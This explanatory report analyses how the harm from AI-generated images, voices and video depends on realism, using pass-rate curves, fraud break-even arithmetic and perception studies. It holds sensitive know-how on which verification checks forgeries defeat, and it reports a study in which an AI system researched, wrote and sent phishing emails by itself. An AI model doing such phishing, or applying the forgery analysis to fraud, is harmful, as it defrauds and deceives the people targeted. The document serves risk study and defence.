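# Misuse that becomes harmful once AI-generated images, voices and video are realistic enough

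## How misuse can depend on output quality

People can misuse AI-generated images, speech and video for fraud, impersonation, harassment or false news. Some of that misuse works only if the output looks or sounds real enough. For example, an employee might ask an image generator for a $40 restaurant receipt to put on an expense claim. If the creased thermal paper looks convincing but half the letters in the restaurant's name aren't real letters, the clerk who handles expenses would reject it. A year later, a newer model might produce the same receipt with clean type and a total that adds up, and the clerk would pay the claim.

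The clerk is a checkpoint, meaning a person or machine that must accept the generated item before it can cause harm. A relative who answers the phone can be a checkpoint, and so can a bank's voice-login system. The pass rate is the share of generated items that a checkpoint accepts as real. Only the picture's lettering improved between the employee's two attempts, but the pass rate rose from roughly zero to a high level.

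### What the generators do, and what a deepfake is

An image generator takes a written description and, in most current products, pictures to imitate or alter. Most generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture that fits the description remains. The user can then ask for changes in ordinary language, and the model alters one part while leaving the rest mostly unchanged. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the image generators available in October 2026. One of them, Google's Nano Banana Pro, accepts up to fourteen reference pictures and can keep five characters recognisable across outputs.

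Voice cloning takes a script and a sample of someone speaking, and produces the script in that person's voice. VALL-E, a research system cited in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), needed only three seconds of speech. Video generators turn a description into a moving clip, often with sound. In *2026 will be the year you get fooled by a deepfake* (2025), Lyu, who runs a media forensics laboratory at the University at Buffalo, wrote that almost anyone could use OpenAI's Sora 2 or Google's Veo 3 to turn an idea into a polished clip in minutes, with a chatbot drafting the script.

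The EU's AI Act defines a deepfake as image, audio or video content that AI has generated or altered, that resembles existing people, objects, places or events, and that would falsely appear authentic or truthful to someone. In its guidelines on the Act, the European Commission (2026) interprets "existing" broadly to include anything that could plausibly exist. This excludes a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower but would seem to include a believable fake restaurant receipt. Photorealistic content is more likely to count as a deepfake, but photorealism "is not determinative" by itself. The setting also matters, as does the audience, since children and elderly people may be easier to fool. A special effect in a film is unlikely to count, because viewers don't expect a film to be a record of events.

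### The parts of fidelity

Fidelity is how closely generated media matches the real thing. It has several parts, and different kinds of misuse depend on different parts.

| Part of fidelity | What gives a weak fake away | Misuse that depends on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visual or acoustic realism | Waxy skin, impossible shadows, flat or metallic speech | False photographs or recordings of a news event |
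| Likeness to a named person | A believable face or voice that belongs to the wrong person | Posing as an executive, a politician or a relative |
| Legible text and layout | Garbled letters, mismatched fonts, sums that don't add up | Forged receipts, invoices, notices and payment screenshots |
| Consistency across frames or images | Flicker, or a face that changes from shot to shot | Fake video, and sets of pictures that seem to confirm each other |
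| Speed of response | Long pauses, or no answer to an unexpected question | Impersonation in a live phone or video call |

These parts have improved at different rates. Wu and colleagues recount a 2022 experiment in which people already performed close to chance when telling synthetic faces from real portraits. Text took longer. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) still presented reliable lettering as a selling point. A system card is a developer's published report on a model's risks, tests and safeguards. The following spring, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) listed "dense text" among the improvements. So for some years a person could have generated a portrait good enough for a fake social media profile, but not a convincing receipt.

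Realism is different from likeness, which is how closely the output resembles a particular person. Someone impersonating a company's finance director might succeed with a scratchy recording that sounds like the director, but would have no use for a flawless portrait of nobody in particular.

Consistency matters most in video. Lyu credits the jump in video quality during 2025 to models that handle a person's identity separately from their movement, which removed much of the flicker and the warping around the eyes and jaw that investigators used to rely on to spot fakes. Consistency also matters in still pictures, because five images of the same damaged car from different angles look like five pieces of evidence. As Wu and colleagues observe, such images corroborate one another only weakly if they all come from the same reference picture.

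Speed of response matters only when the target can reply. A recorded clip stops working once the target asks a question. In December 2025, Lyu expected the next advances to be in real-time interaction, with synthetic callers that react to the other person during the call.

Price and output volume are separate from fidelity, but they affect which images a clerk has to check. If a picture costs almost nothing to make, a user can generate twenty and submit the best one. A test of the model's average output would then understate the problem, because the clerk sees only the best image.

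Many kinds of misuse require several parts of the output to be convincing. A forged identity card, for example, needs a believable portrait, correct lettering and background patterns that hold up under close inspection. Until all three are good enough, improvements in one or two of them may lead to very little extra fraud.

### The harm curve

To say how much harm a given level of fidelity brings, it helps to have a definition of expected harm. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, give one for each route by which a person might misuse AI:

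expected harm = number of attempts per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

They then subtract the harm that would have occurred without AI to find the harm that AI adds. Their examples are cyberattacks and biological weapons, but the same calculation works for forged media. Suppose that employees at a large firm submit 1,000 generated receipts a year, each for $40. The firm loses $400 if 1% of them are accepted and $24,000 if 60% are, even though the number of receipts and the amount claimed on each stay the same. In practice, the number of attempts would probably also rise as people learned that the forgeries worked. Some of the loss would have occurred without the image generator, since people forged receipts with photo editors long before, so that part is subtracted.

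Each kind of misuse has its own harm curve, which plots the expected harm from that misuse against fidelity.

Some misuse does serious harm even when the output is unrealistic, and more realism changes the harm comparatively little. A degrading sexual image of a real person can humiliate them even if every viewer knows that a machine made it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, gives child sexual abuse material as its example of content that does harm even when it is clearly synthetic.

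Other kinds of misuse become steadily more harmful as output quality improves. For example, the people who see a false picture of a politician spreading on social media differ greatly in eyesight, attention and prior suspicion. A crude version deceives a few of them and each improvement deceives a few more, so no single level of quality separates failure from success.

The receipt's curve stays low and then turns steep. A single clerk applies about the same standard to every claim, rejecting nearly everything that falls short of it and paying nearly everything that meets it. The point at which a particular misuse starts to work often enough to do real damage is its misuse threshold. What makes this shape awkward is the long low stretch before the threshold. Anyone who judged the danger by counting cases of fraud would find hardly any, release after release, while the lettering kept improving.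 (The arithmetic that makes some curves so steep comes in the next section.)

All of these shapes are sketches. Drawing one accurately would require knowing how many forgeries people submit, how good they are and how many get through, and most of that information is missing. Wu and colleagues similarly decided against calculating a single risk score for image generators because public sources offer no common tests and no representative figures on exposure.

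### When fooling people and doing damage come apart

Researchers often measure the perceptual threshold, the level of fidelity at which people can no longer tell generated media from real media better than some stated rate. It may sometimes coincide with the misuse threshold, but a fake well below the perceptual threshold can still do damage, and being well above it does not necessarily make a fake harmful.

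A forged identity document can cause harm before it is realistic enough to fool an expert. In *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, Vinogradov (2026) tested a range of publicly available image models and inspected the results as a document examiner would. The models got the layout and colours about right, but they smoothed away fine security patterns, mangled tiny print, and produced "engraved" portraits that looked like grey photographs. Vinogradov concludes that the models, used without modification, are a limited threat wherever checks extend to material and texture. The study is qualitative and did not measure pass rates. Vinogradov also notes real cases in which verification services accepted deepfake or manipulated documents, and takes this as a sign that some services check little beyond general appearance. A hurried clerk can likewise accept a forgery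 that an expert would spot.

The channel can widen this gap. A channel is the medium through which an item reaches its target, such as a phone line, a small screen or a compressed video call. Vinogradov points out that blur, low resolution and compression hide the details an examiner needs, and that past some point nobody can reliably tell whether a document is genuine or forged. Lyu notes that on low-resolution video calls and social media, fakes already fool people without special training. A fake has to match only the details that the channel preserves, so any statement about a perceptual threshold needs to specify both the observer and the channel.

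A fake can be perfectly realistic and still cause no damage. Wu and colleagues give the example of a fabricated screenshot of a bank transfer, which causes a loss when staff accept it as proof of payment instead of checking the transaction records. If they check, they find no such payment and the fraud fails, even if everyone in the accounts department believed the screenshot. In an office that checks its records, the misuse threshold is far above the perceptual threshold, and arguably doesn't exist, because improving the image can't add a payment to the ledger.

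The same model's output can be realistic enough to cause harm at one company but fall far short at another. How the output is presented also affects how realistic it must be. Wu and colleagues argue that even a visibly imperfect image can cause an expensive mistake if the recipient defers to the sender's apparent authority.

Asking people to be more careful seems much less effective than a records check. In a study cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, warning labels on AI-generated videos doubled the share that participants correctly identified, from 10.7% to 21.6%, but participants still failed to recognise nearly four in five.

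OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* acknowledges that the model's "heightened realism" could, without safeguards, allow more convincing deepfakes. OpenAI gave almost the same warning about version 2.0. The newer card's main safety figures measure how well the filters work, not how often a claims clerk or a worried parent would take the output for real. OpenAI tested the system with prompts designed to produce forbidden images and counted how many such images would have reached the user. The rate was 1.09% for one version of the new model and 1.64% for its predecessor, a difference too small to be statistically significant.

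A developer can measure fidelity before release, but the rate at which fakes get past checks depends on how other organizations verify what they see and hear, and it can change whenever an insurer adds or drops a check. It is unclear whether a developer can still predict, early enough to act, when a small gain in fidelity will cause a large increase in harm.

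## Why a small gain in realism can cause a large rise in harm

Psychologists often describe a yes-or-no judgement with a psychometric function, an S-shaped curve that gives the probability of the judgement as the strength of a stimulus changes. The stimulus might be a faint tone that a listener either hears or misses. For the expense clerk, the stimulus is the fidelity of a forged receipt, and the judgement is that the receipt is real:

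p(q) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(q − q0)))

Here q is fidelity and p(q) is the pass rate at that fidelity. The midpoint, q0, is the fidelity at which the clerk accepts half of the fakes. The steepness, k, sets how quickly the clerk goes from rejecting nearly all of them to accepting nearly all of them, and exp is the exponential function. Suppose that fidelity runs from 0 to 10, that q0 is 6 and that k is 2:

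| Fidelity | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pass rate | 0.03% | 0.25% | 1.8% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |

Raising the receipt's realism from 2 to 3 adds about a fifth of a percentage point to the pass rate, while an equal improvement from 5 to 6 adds 38 points. The early gains are still large in proportion, since each step at the bottom of the curve multiplies the pass rate by about seven.

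The curve's steepness, k, depends on who checks the fake. It is high for a single clerk and low for a varied crowd of social media users, because each user is fooled at a different level of realism and averaging their S-curves produces a gentle slope.

The formula is a simplification. A tired clerk will sometimes pay a claim with an obviously fake receipt, so the real curve may start above zero. It may also level off well below 100%, because a clerk who asks for a card statement will reject some perfect forgeries. Fidelity also has no natural unit, and stretching or squeezing its scale changes the shape of the curve. A gain can therefore only be called "small" on some separate measure, such as the share of letters the generator draws correctly.

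### Several checks in a row

An expense claim might go to a manager, then a clerk, then an auditor. If the three checks are independent, meaning that one person's mistake doesn't make the next person's more likely, their pass rates multiply. If each person accepts half of the fakes, one in eight gets through all three checks (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125). If greater realism raises each person's acceptance rate to 80%, about half get through (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512). A 60% increase in the pass rate at each check therefore roughly quadruples the overall pass rate.

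Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a blog post about sudden gains in AI ability, illustrates the same arithmetic with coins. As a biased coin becomes more likely to land heads, the chance that several such coins all land heads stays low for a long time and then climbs steeply. The more coins there are, the steeper the climb. With ten checks instead of three, raising the chance of passing each one from 0.5 to 0.8 would multiply the chance of passing them all by 110.

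Real checks are rarely independent. If the manager, the clerk and the auditor all look only for garbled lettering, a receipt that fools one of them fools all three, so the firm effectively has a single check. The overall pass rate then rises from 0.5 to 0.8 with the improvement. This correlation makes the curve less steep, but only because the firm had so little protection to begin with. One improvement in the generator, such as clean lettering, can also defeat every check at once.

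A records check caps the overall pass rate. If the auditor compares each claim with the company's card records and misses only 1% of false ones, the rate can't exceed 1%, even if the manager and the clerk accept every forgery.

Repeated attempts can make fakes harmful even when most are rejected, because an attacker may need only one success. If a clerk accepts 5% of forged receipts, an employee who submits twenty has a 64% chance of getting at least one paid. (The formula is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the acceptance rate and N is the number of attempts.) But each rejected receipt might alert someone.

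*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) models this trade-off for phishing, messages that trick people into clicking a harmful link. It uses rough estimates of how often people click and how often someone raises the alarm. If each message has a 3% chance of fooling its recipient, the attacker has at best a 28% chance of getting in undetected, after about 26 messages. If each has a 30% chance, the attacker's best chance rises to 84%, after only nine messages. Software that catches a quarter of the messages brings it back down to 28%, and the attacker does best by stopping after two. So even a poor forgery can be dangerous when it is easy to retry, but it is much less dangerous when a failed attempt has consequences.

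### Software with a fixed cut-off

Some checks are automated. Identity-verification software may score each submitted photograph and accept any that scores above a fixed cut-off, and voice-login systems can work similarly. If the score depended only on realism, the pass rate would jump from zero to 100% at the cut-off.

The software's scores for forgeries vary with lighting, compression and differences between one output and the next. Suppose a forgery needs a score of 0.80 to pass, and a new generator raises the average score from 0.78 to 0.81. If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.01, the pass rate jumps from 2% to 84%. With a standard deviation of 0.05, it rises only from 34% to 58%. The more consistent the software and the forgeries are, the more abruptly the pass rate rises as the average score crosses the cut-off.

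Software also removes some of the protection that comes from differences between human checkers. A forgery that fools one clerk may fail with the next, but one that passes the software at one company will probably pass at every other company that uses the same product with the same cut-off. The operator can raise the cut-off, but will then turn away more genuine customers.

### When an attempt starts to pay

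The pass rate also affects how many people bother to try. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) includes a simple economic model of cyberattacks that carries over to forged media:

expected profit per attempt = pV − c

A rational attacker who wants money goes ahead only if the probability of success, p, is greater than c/V, where c is the cost of an attempt and V is the gain from a success. Suppose a fraud would bring in $2,000 and each attempt costs $40 in time and tools. The attacker breaks even at p = 0.02, loses $20 per attempt on average at 0.01, and makes $20 on average at 0.03. Raising p from 0.01 to 0.03 takes an improvement in realism from about 3.7 to 4.3 on the ten-point scale above.

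When the pass rate rises past the break-even point, the number of attempts rises too, and both increase expected harm. Suppose that 100 people a year tried this fraud while it lost money, out of optimism or ignorance, and that 1,000 try it once it is profitable. If each victim loses the same $2,000 that the attacker gains, annual losses rise thirtyfold, from $2,000 to $60,000, because there are ten times as many attempts and each is three times as likely to succeed. The victim's loss may well be larger than the attacker's gain, for example if news of the theft drives away customers.

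In this example, the fraud breaks even when the checkpoint still rejects 98% of the fakes. A study finding that people catch 97% of forgeries would sound reassuring, but the fraud would already be profitable. This is one way the misuse threshold can be far below the perceptual threshold.

New attackers usually arrive more gradually than the example suggests, because they differ in how they value their time and in whom they target. If a success is worth $100,000, an attempt costing $40 breaks even at a pass rate of 0.04%. Impersonating a finance director may therefore become profitable long before forging a lunch receipt does. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) argues similarly that hackers seldom attack software with only a handful of users because the possible profit doesn't cover the cost of finding a flaw. As costs fall or success rates rise, smaller targets become worth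 attacking.

Some would-be fraudsters may stay away until the pass rate is clearly above the break-even point. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, an economic analysis of online fraud, points out that an attacker with a small budget can run out of money even when attempts are profitable on average. In the example, $2,000 buys 50 attempts, and at a pass rate of 3% there is a 22% chance that all of them fail. The attacker also doesn't know the pass rate in advance and has to spend money to find out.

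### Cheaper attempts can cause the same surge

The break-even formula has three quantities in it, and only one of them depends on fidelity.

| Change | Pass rate | Gain from a success | Cost of an attempt | Expected profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 1% | $2,000 | $40 | −$20 |
| More realistic fakes | 3% | $2,000 | $40 | +$20 |
| Cheaper attempts | 1% | $2,000 | $10 | +$10 |
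| Richer targets | 1% | $6,000 | $40 | +$20 |

Each of the factors in the last three rows could bring in new attackers and cause a sudden rise in reported fraud, so a rise alone doesn't show that the fakes crossed a quality threshold.

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) describes the best illustration, an experiment that sent different kinds of phishing email to 101 volunteers. Ordinary spam got 12% of its recipients to click a link. Emails by human experts got 54%, and so did emails that an AI system researched, wrote and sent by itself. The expert emails took 30 minutes each, and the automated ones took about a minute of human time.

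The study then estimated profits, assuming that a successful fraud brings in $136, that 2.35% of clicks lead to one, and that the attacker could otherwise earn an average US wage. On those assumptions, the human expert loses $31.10 an hour and the AI system's operator makes $65.70. The two kinds of email were equally convincing, so the whole difference comes from cost. Moving from spam to expert writing more than quadrupled the click rate but only cut the loss from $33.10 to $31.10 an hour, partly because the better emails took twice as long to produce. The dollar figures are shaky because the 2.35% comes from legitimate marketing and the estimate leaves out the time needed to turn a click into money, which makes all of the methods look more profitable than they are.

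Attackers must also recover their start-up costs. The same study put the cost of building such a system at about $16,120 and calculated that, at Russian wages and the same 2.35% rate, an attacker would have to target roughly 10,200 people to recover it. If someone else releases a ready-made tool, most of that cost disappears, and small operations suddenly become profitable even though the emails are unchanged. In Bono's game-theoretic model of attackers and defenders (*The Adversarial Discount*, 2026), high adoption costs also kept attackers on conventional methods. Bono assumes the cost is about zero today, in which case attackers use AI whatever the defender does.

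Image generators have also become easier to obtain. Anyone can download and run a model with open weights. Zhang and colleagues note that this removes the provider's fees, refusal rules and usage logs. Wu and colleagues add that the user still pays for hardware and electricity. A forger who switches from a filtered online service to an open model might commit more fraud even if the images are slightly less realistic.

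A company that recorded every attempt to get a fake past its checks, including the ones it rejected, could test whether a rise in harm came from more realistic fakes or only cheaper ones. More realistic fakes should raise the pass rate, while cheaper ones should raise the number of attempts and leave the pass rate about the same. But a forger who submits only the best of many cheap images raises the pass rate without any improvement in the model. The pass rate can also shift because defenders change their checks after losing money. Most public evidence is limited to reported incidents, which don't separate the number of attempts from the success rate. Wu and colleagues conclude that public reporting can't measure how common misuse of current image generators is.

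### When an unconvincing message pays better

In the model so far, a more convincing fake is always at least as useful to the attacker. Herley found an exception in the emails that promise a share of a West African fortune. Of the scam emails catalogued on one website, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% named a different West African country. Many people associate Nigeria with this scam, so naming it seems an odd choice for a scammer who wants replies.

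Herley's explanation is that the scammer doesn't want replies from everyone. Sending the first email takes almost no effort, but each person who answers requires hours of correspondence. Most people who reply to a plausible email would become suspicious before sending any money, wasting those hours. An absurd story puts those people off at the start and leaves the few who are gullible enough to pay.

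As an invented example, suppose that handling each reply costs a scammer $40 and each victim pays $2,000. An absurd email draws 100 replies, and five of those people pay, for a profit of $6,000. A plausible email draws 1,000 replies, and eight pay, so the scammer finds more victims but loses $24,000. An email breaks even when 2% of the people who reply pay, and the plausible one falls below that rate because it attracts so many sceptics.

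The curve reverses like this only if follow-up takes a lot of work, people who will actually pay are rare, and the sceptics whom a better message attracts drop out late. A forged receipt meets none of these conditions. The clerk's acceptance completes the fraud, so no correspondence follows, and a sceptical clerk rejects the claim. Herley also makes an exception for spam, where a failed attempt costs almost nothing and the sender has no reason to hold back.

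AI may move more scams into that second category. If a chatbot handled the correspondence for $1 per reply, the plausible email in the example would make $15,000 and the absurd one $9,900, so the scammer would have a reason to write the plausible one.

Even where Herley's argument holds, access to a better generator wouldn't reduce harm, since the scammer can keep sending the absurd version. The curve would level off instead of falling. The argument is also about how believable the story is, not how realistic a picture looks. A scammer might open with a ridiculous story and still benefit from a flawless photograph of a bank document once the victim is interested. Herley proposed the theory to explain the emails and did not run a trial comparing absurd messages with believable ones.

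### Is the jump only in the measurement?

Researchers have argued over a similar pattern in language models. Some abilities, such as arithmetic, seemed to be absent from small models and then appear suddenly in larger ones. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) proposed that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers.

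Their reasoning uses the multiplication described above. A model writes its answer in tokens, which are pieces of text such as a digit. If the score counts only perfect answers and an answer has five tokens, the chance of success is roughly the per-token success rate to the fifth power. Steady progress on each token then looks like a long failure followed by a breakthrough. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the same arithmetic answers from OpenAI's GPT-3 models by the number of wrong tokens, the improvement was smooth. They also created a jump on purpose. In a family of small networks that compress and reconstruct images, the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the share of images with an error below a chosen cut-off rose sharply.

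The same objection applies to forged media, but it is much weaker against a claim about harm than against a claim about the generator. A headline that AI receipts have "suddenly" become convincing may describe a generator that improved steadily while people counted only acceptances and rejections. The researcher didn't choose that pass/fail measure, because a clerk shown a fake receipt either pays the $40 or doesn't. Where such a threshold exists, harm can rise sharply even though realism improves gradually. Windows on Theory compares this to an athlete training to clear a one-metre hurdle, whose jumps get higher gradually but whose chance of clearing it rises sharply.

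Later research has found jumps that smooth scoring doesn't remove. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) re-scored two exam-style tests by the probability a model gave to the right answer. Performance still started rising sharply only after the model's prediction error in training had fallen below a certain point. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, concludes that smooth scoring removes some jumps but not others.

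In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined what changes inside language models when an ability appears suddenly. They studied Pythia, a published family of models with copies saved throughout training, in sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each size had ten versions, trained from different random starting points. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability of the correct token stayed very low, then jumped between one saved copy and the next. The timing of the jump varied with the starting point. Larger models learned the task earlier on average, and some of the smaller ones never learned it. The jump coincided with changes in attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens influence the next one. Putting the new attention patterns into the copy saved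 just before the jump recovered most of the improvement.

These results come from language models, so they don't establish that an image generator learns lettering or consistent faces in the same abrupt way, but they are a reason not to assume that fidelity always rises smoothly. A sudden increase in harm could come from a jump in what the generator can do, from a checkpoint where a small gain in realism lets many more fakes through, or from both.

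Schaeffer and colleagues also identified a simpler reason for false surprises: researchers tested too few examples to see low success rates. This matters when fraud is profitable even at a pass rate of 2%. If a tester shows a clerk 50 forged receipts, each with a 2% chance of passing, there is a 36% chance that the clerk rejects them all and the tester records a pass rate of zero. With 200 receipts, that chance falls to about 2%.

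## Measuring whether people can tell generated media from real

Few researchers can measure how often fakes deceive people in real settings, such as how many forged receipts a clerk accepts at work. Most recruit volunteers, show or play them a mix of real and generated items, and record how often they tell the two apart. The result depends on how researchers ask the question, which items they pick, how long volunteers get with each item, and whether volunteers know that some items are fake. Two valid studies of the same generator can therefore report very different figures.

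### Asking "real or fake?"

In the simplest test, people judge one item at a time. In *Warning* (Mai, Bray and colleagues, 2023), about 260 people listened to 20 clips each, roughly half of them synthetic, and said whether each was real or fake. They flagged 73% of the synthetic clips as fake, but also 32% of the genuine recordings. Overall, 70% of their answers were correct.

None of these figures alone shows how well the listeners could hear a difference. Someone who answers "fake" every time catches every fake, and someone who always answers "real" catches none, but both are equally unable to tell them apart. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates ability from habit by combining two rates:

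d-prime = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

The hit rate is the share of fakes that people flag as fake, and the false alarm rate is the share of real items they flag as fake. The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. If viewers flag 80% of fakes and 30% of real items, z(80%) is 0.84, z(30%) is −0.52, and d-prime, the difference between them, is about 1.37. If they flagged 80% of both, d-prime would be zero.

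The same two rates also give the response bias, which is a person's general tendency to answer "real" or "fake":

c = −½ × [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

A person's c is negative if they lean towards answering "fake" and positive if they lean towards "real". The viewers in the example have a c of −0.16, a slight lean towards "fake". The table compares them with three other viewers who have the same d-prime of 1.37 but lean differently.

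| Viewer | Fakes flagged | Real items flagged | Correct answers if half the items are fake | Response bias (c) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very suspicious | 95% | 61% | 67% | −0.96 |
| The example above | 80% | 30% | 75% | −0.16 |
| Trusting | 50% | 9% | 71% | 0.68 |
| Very trusting | 17% | 1% | 58% | 1.64 |

A study that reported only the share of fakes caught would give these viewers scores from 95% down to 17%, although they are all equally good at telling real from fake. (The formula assumes that real and fake items each leave a bell-shaped spread of impressions, equally wide, which is only roughly true in practice.)

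Two studies show why both numbers are useful. In *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026), 973 American adults watched silent clips of everyday scenes and classified 62.5% of them correctly. The average d-prime was 0.66 and the bias was close to zero, so people made mistakes because they could barely see a difference, not because they trusted everything. In one experiment from *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025), listeners called 58% of cloned voices human. That figure alone would suggest gullibility, but they called only 62% of the real recordings human, and the d-prime was 0.10.

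### When fakes are rare

Most tests make about half of the items fake. A clerk or a social media user usually meets a much smaller share, which changes what an alarm is worth. Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, set out the calculation. If a fraction b of all items is fake, then:

share of alarms that are right = (hits × b) / (hits × b + false alarms × (1 − b))

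If viewers who flag 80% of fakes and 30% of real items see 1,000 items, of which 1% are fake, they will flag eight of the ten fakes and 297 of the 990 real items. About 97% of the items they flag will therefore be real. In a test with equal numbers of real and fake items, that share would be only 27%.

Being less suspicious helps little. The very trusting viewer in the table would raise about 12 alarms, about 10 of them false, and would miss eight of the ten fakes. A clerk who learns that nearly all their suspicions are wrong may well stop acting on them, and this problem is not visible in a laboratory score of 75%.

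### Showing the real item next to the fake

In a forced-choice test, people see or hear two items, one real and one generated, and pick out the fake, so a general habit of answering "real" or "fake" can't affect the score. Mai and colleagues gave this version to another 269 people, using the same sentence for both clips in each pair. These listeners chose correctly 86% of the time, compared with 70% for the people who heard one clip at a time.

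Part of that gap arises because two items provide more evidence than one. In theory, a person's forced-choice score is the share of a standard normal curve below d-prime divided by √2. A viewer with a d-prime of 1.37 should score 83% on a forced-choice test but at most about 75% on a real-or-fake test. The single-clip results from Mai and colleagues imply a d-prime of about 1.07, which predicts 78% for pairs. Their listeners scored higher on pairs than predicted, probably because hearing the same words twice made small flaws easier to notice.

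Forced-choice tests are good at revealing slight differences but, as Mai and colleagues acknowledge, they are a poor simulation of fraud. A parent who gets a call from what sounds like their crying child has no genuine recording of the same words to compare it with.

A perceptual threshold also depends on the test used. If researchers define it as the fidelity at which people get 75% right, an unbiased viewer reaches that rate at a d-prime of about 1.35 in a real-or-fake test and about 0.95 in a forced-choice test. A generator could therefore have crossed the threshold on one test but not the other.

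### Ratings and mean opinion scores

Researchers can also ask people to rate how real something seems. Lavan and colleagues had listeners rate voices from 0 to 100, and cloned voices averaged 56.6, compared with 57.6 for human ones. Ratings can capture differences of degree that yes-or-no answers miss, but they can't show how real a voice must sound to persuade someone to send money.

Sometimes ratings reveal a difference that people fail to report when asked directly. Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, asked 47 listeners to mark any part of a recording that sounded artificial. The listeners detected wholly synthetic speech at below-chance rates, but their ratings of qualities such as how mechanical or expressive the voice sounded still differed between real and synthetic speech. (Chance is a slippery idea in a marking task. A listener who marks nothing scores zero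 on a wholly synthetic clip and 100% on a genuine one, so a low score may partly reflect reluctance to mark.)

Speech engineers mostly use the mean opinion score, the average of listeners' ratings on a scale from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). A rise from 3.8 to 4.5 doesn't reliably show how much closer a system has come to human speech, because listeners adjust their use of the scale to the samples in the test. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, started with old ratings of 187 sources, mostly speech synthesizers of varying quality along with some natural speech. They then had new listeners rate only the best half, the best quarter and so on, down to the top eleven. One system's score fell by 1.28 points when it was rated alongside only the other ten. In the original test, no listener gave any of those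 eleven the lowest rating, but many did when they heard only those eleven.

Cooper and Yamagishi note that Tacotron 2, a well-known speech synthesizer, scored 4.53 in a 2018 paper, 4.20 in 2020 and 3.01 in 2022. The tests differed in many ways, but the score probably fell partly because listeners were hearing it alongside better systems. *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues, 2025), a set of guidelines for reviewers, warns against comparing scores from separate tests at all.

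A mean opinion score may not measure deception, because someone can rate a voice as pleasant and clear while being certain that a machine produced it. Cooper and Yamagishi told listeners that every voice was computer-generated, although five of the top eleven sources were natural speech.

Whether people judge an item real or fake also depends on the other items in the test. Lavan and colleagues used the same 40 human recordings in three experiments and found that better fakes made people doubt real voices. Listeners called 81% of the human recordings human when the other voices were fairly obvious fakes, 62% when the others were good clones, and 72% when the test contained both.

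### What makes some fakes harder to spot

The largest study of these influences, *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025), used a public website where visitors could test how well they told real photographs of people from generated ones. It collected 749,828 observations from 50,444 participants between February and August 2024. Most of the findings come from the main phase, which produced 539,749 observations using 149 real photographs and 450 images generated by Midjourney, Adobe's Firefly and Stable Diffusion. A second phase added 482 images to study the effect of hand-picking images.

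Participants correctly identified 76% of the generated images and 74% of the real ones, which corresponds to a d-prime of about 1.35. These averages exclude 68 generated images and four real ones that more than 90% of people got right, so they understate how well people performed on the full set. Of the 15,205 participants who saw at least ten images, 34% got nine or more of their first ten right, compared with about 1% expected from guessing.

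Accuracy also varied widely between generated images, from 32% to 99% before the exclusions. Kamali and colleagues expected simple scenes to be harder to judge because a close-up portrait with a blurred background gives the image generator few chances to make mistakes. The averages only partly support this. People spotted 72.7% of generated portraits, 77.2% of full-body pictures and 76.2% of posed groups, but only 73.4% of candid groups, which were the most complicated scenes. The difference is clearer in the hardest tenth of the set, which included about 16% of portraits and 3% of posed groups.

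Kamali and colleagues also labelled the visible flaws in the 218 generated images that fewer than 80% of people recognized as fake. Anatomical flaws include extra fingers and merged limbs. Stylistic flaws include waxy skin and a glossy, cinematic look. Functional flaws are details that couldn't work in reality, such as slack guitar strings, a backpack strap that blends into a jacket, or garbled lettering. Average accuracy was nearly the same for all three types, at 65.0% for anatomical flaws, 64.9% for stylistic and 64.1% for functional. But people's accuracy was between 40% and 60%, close to guessing, on a third of the images with functional flaws, compared with a little over a fifth of the images with the other two types.

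One reason may be that people check for the wrong kinds of flaws. Participants mentioned anatomy in 61% of their written explanations and functional flaws in only 21%, although functional flaws were the most common type in the labelled images. Someone who has learned to count the fingers in an image may not check whether the writing on a shirt makes sense.

The study has some limits. Visitors chose to take part, were probably more interested in the subject than most people, and learned the right answer after every image. The generators also date from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence of how well people can spot images from current models. The factors that affected accuracy are more likely than the percentages to hold for newer models.

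### Hand-picked fakes and average ones

The 450 generated images were chosen from more than 3,000 because they didn't look fake at first glance. To measure the effect of this selection, Kamali and colleagues reran the prompts for 39 of the chosen images at least 11 times each and kept every result. The hand-picked images were harder to spot than 84% of the new ones. Only 37% of viewers identified one hand-picked portrait as generated. For 12 more images made from the same prompt, that share was 42% for the most convincing, 59% for the middle one and 83% for the least convincing.

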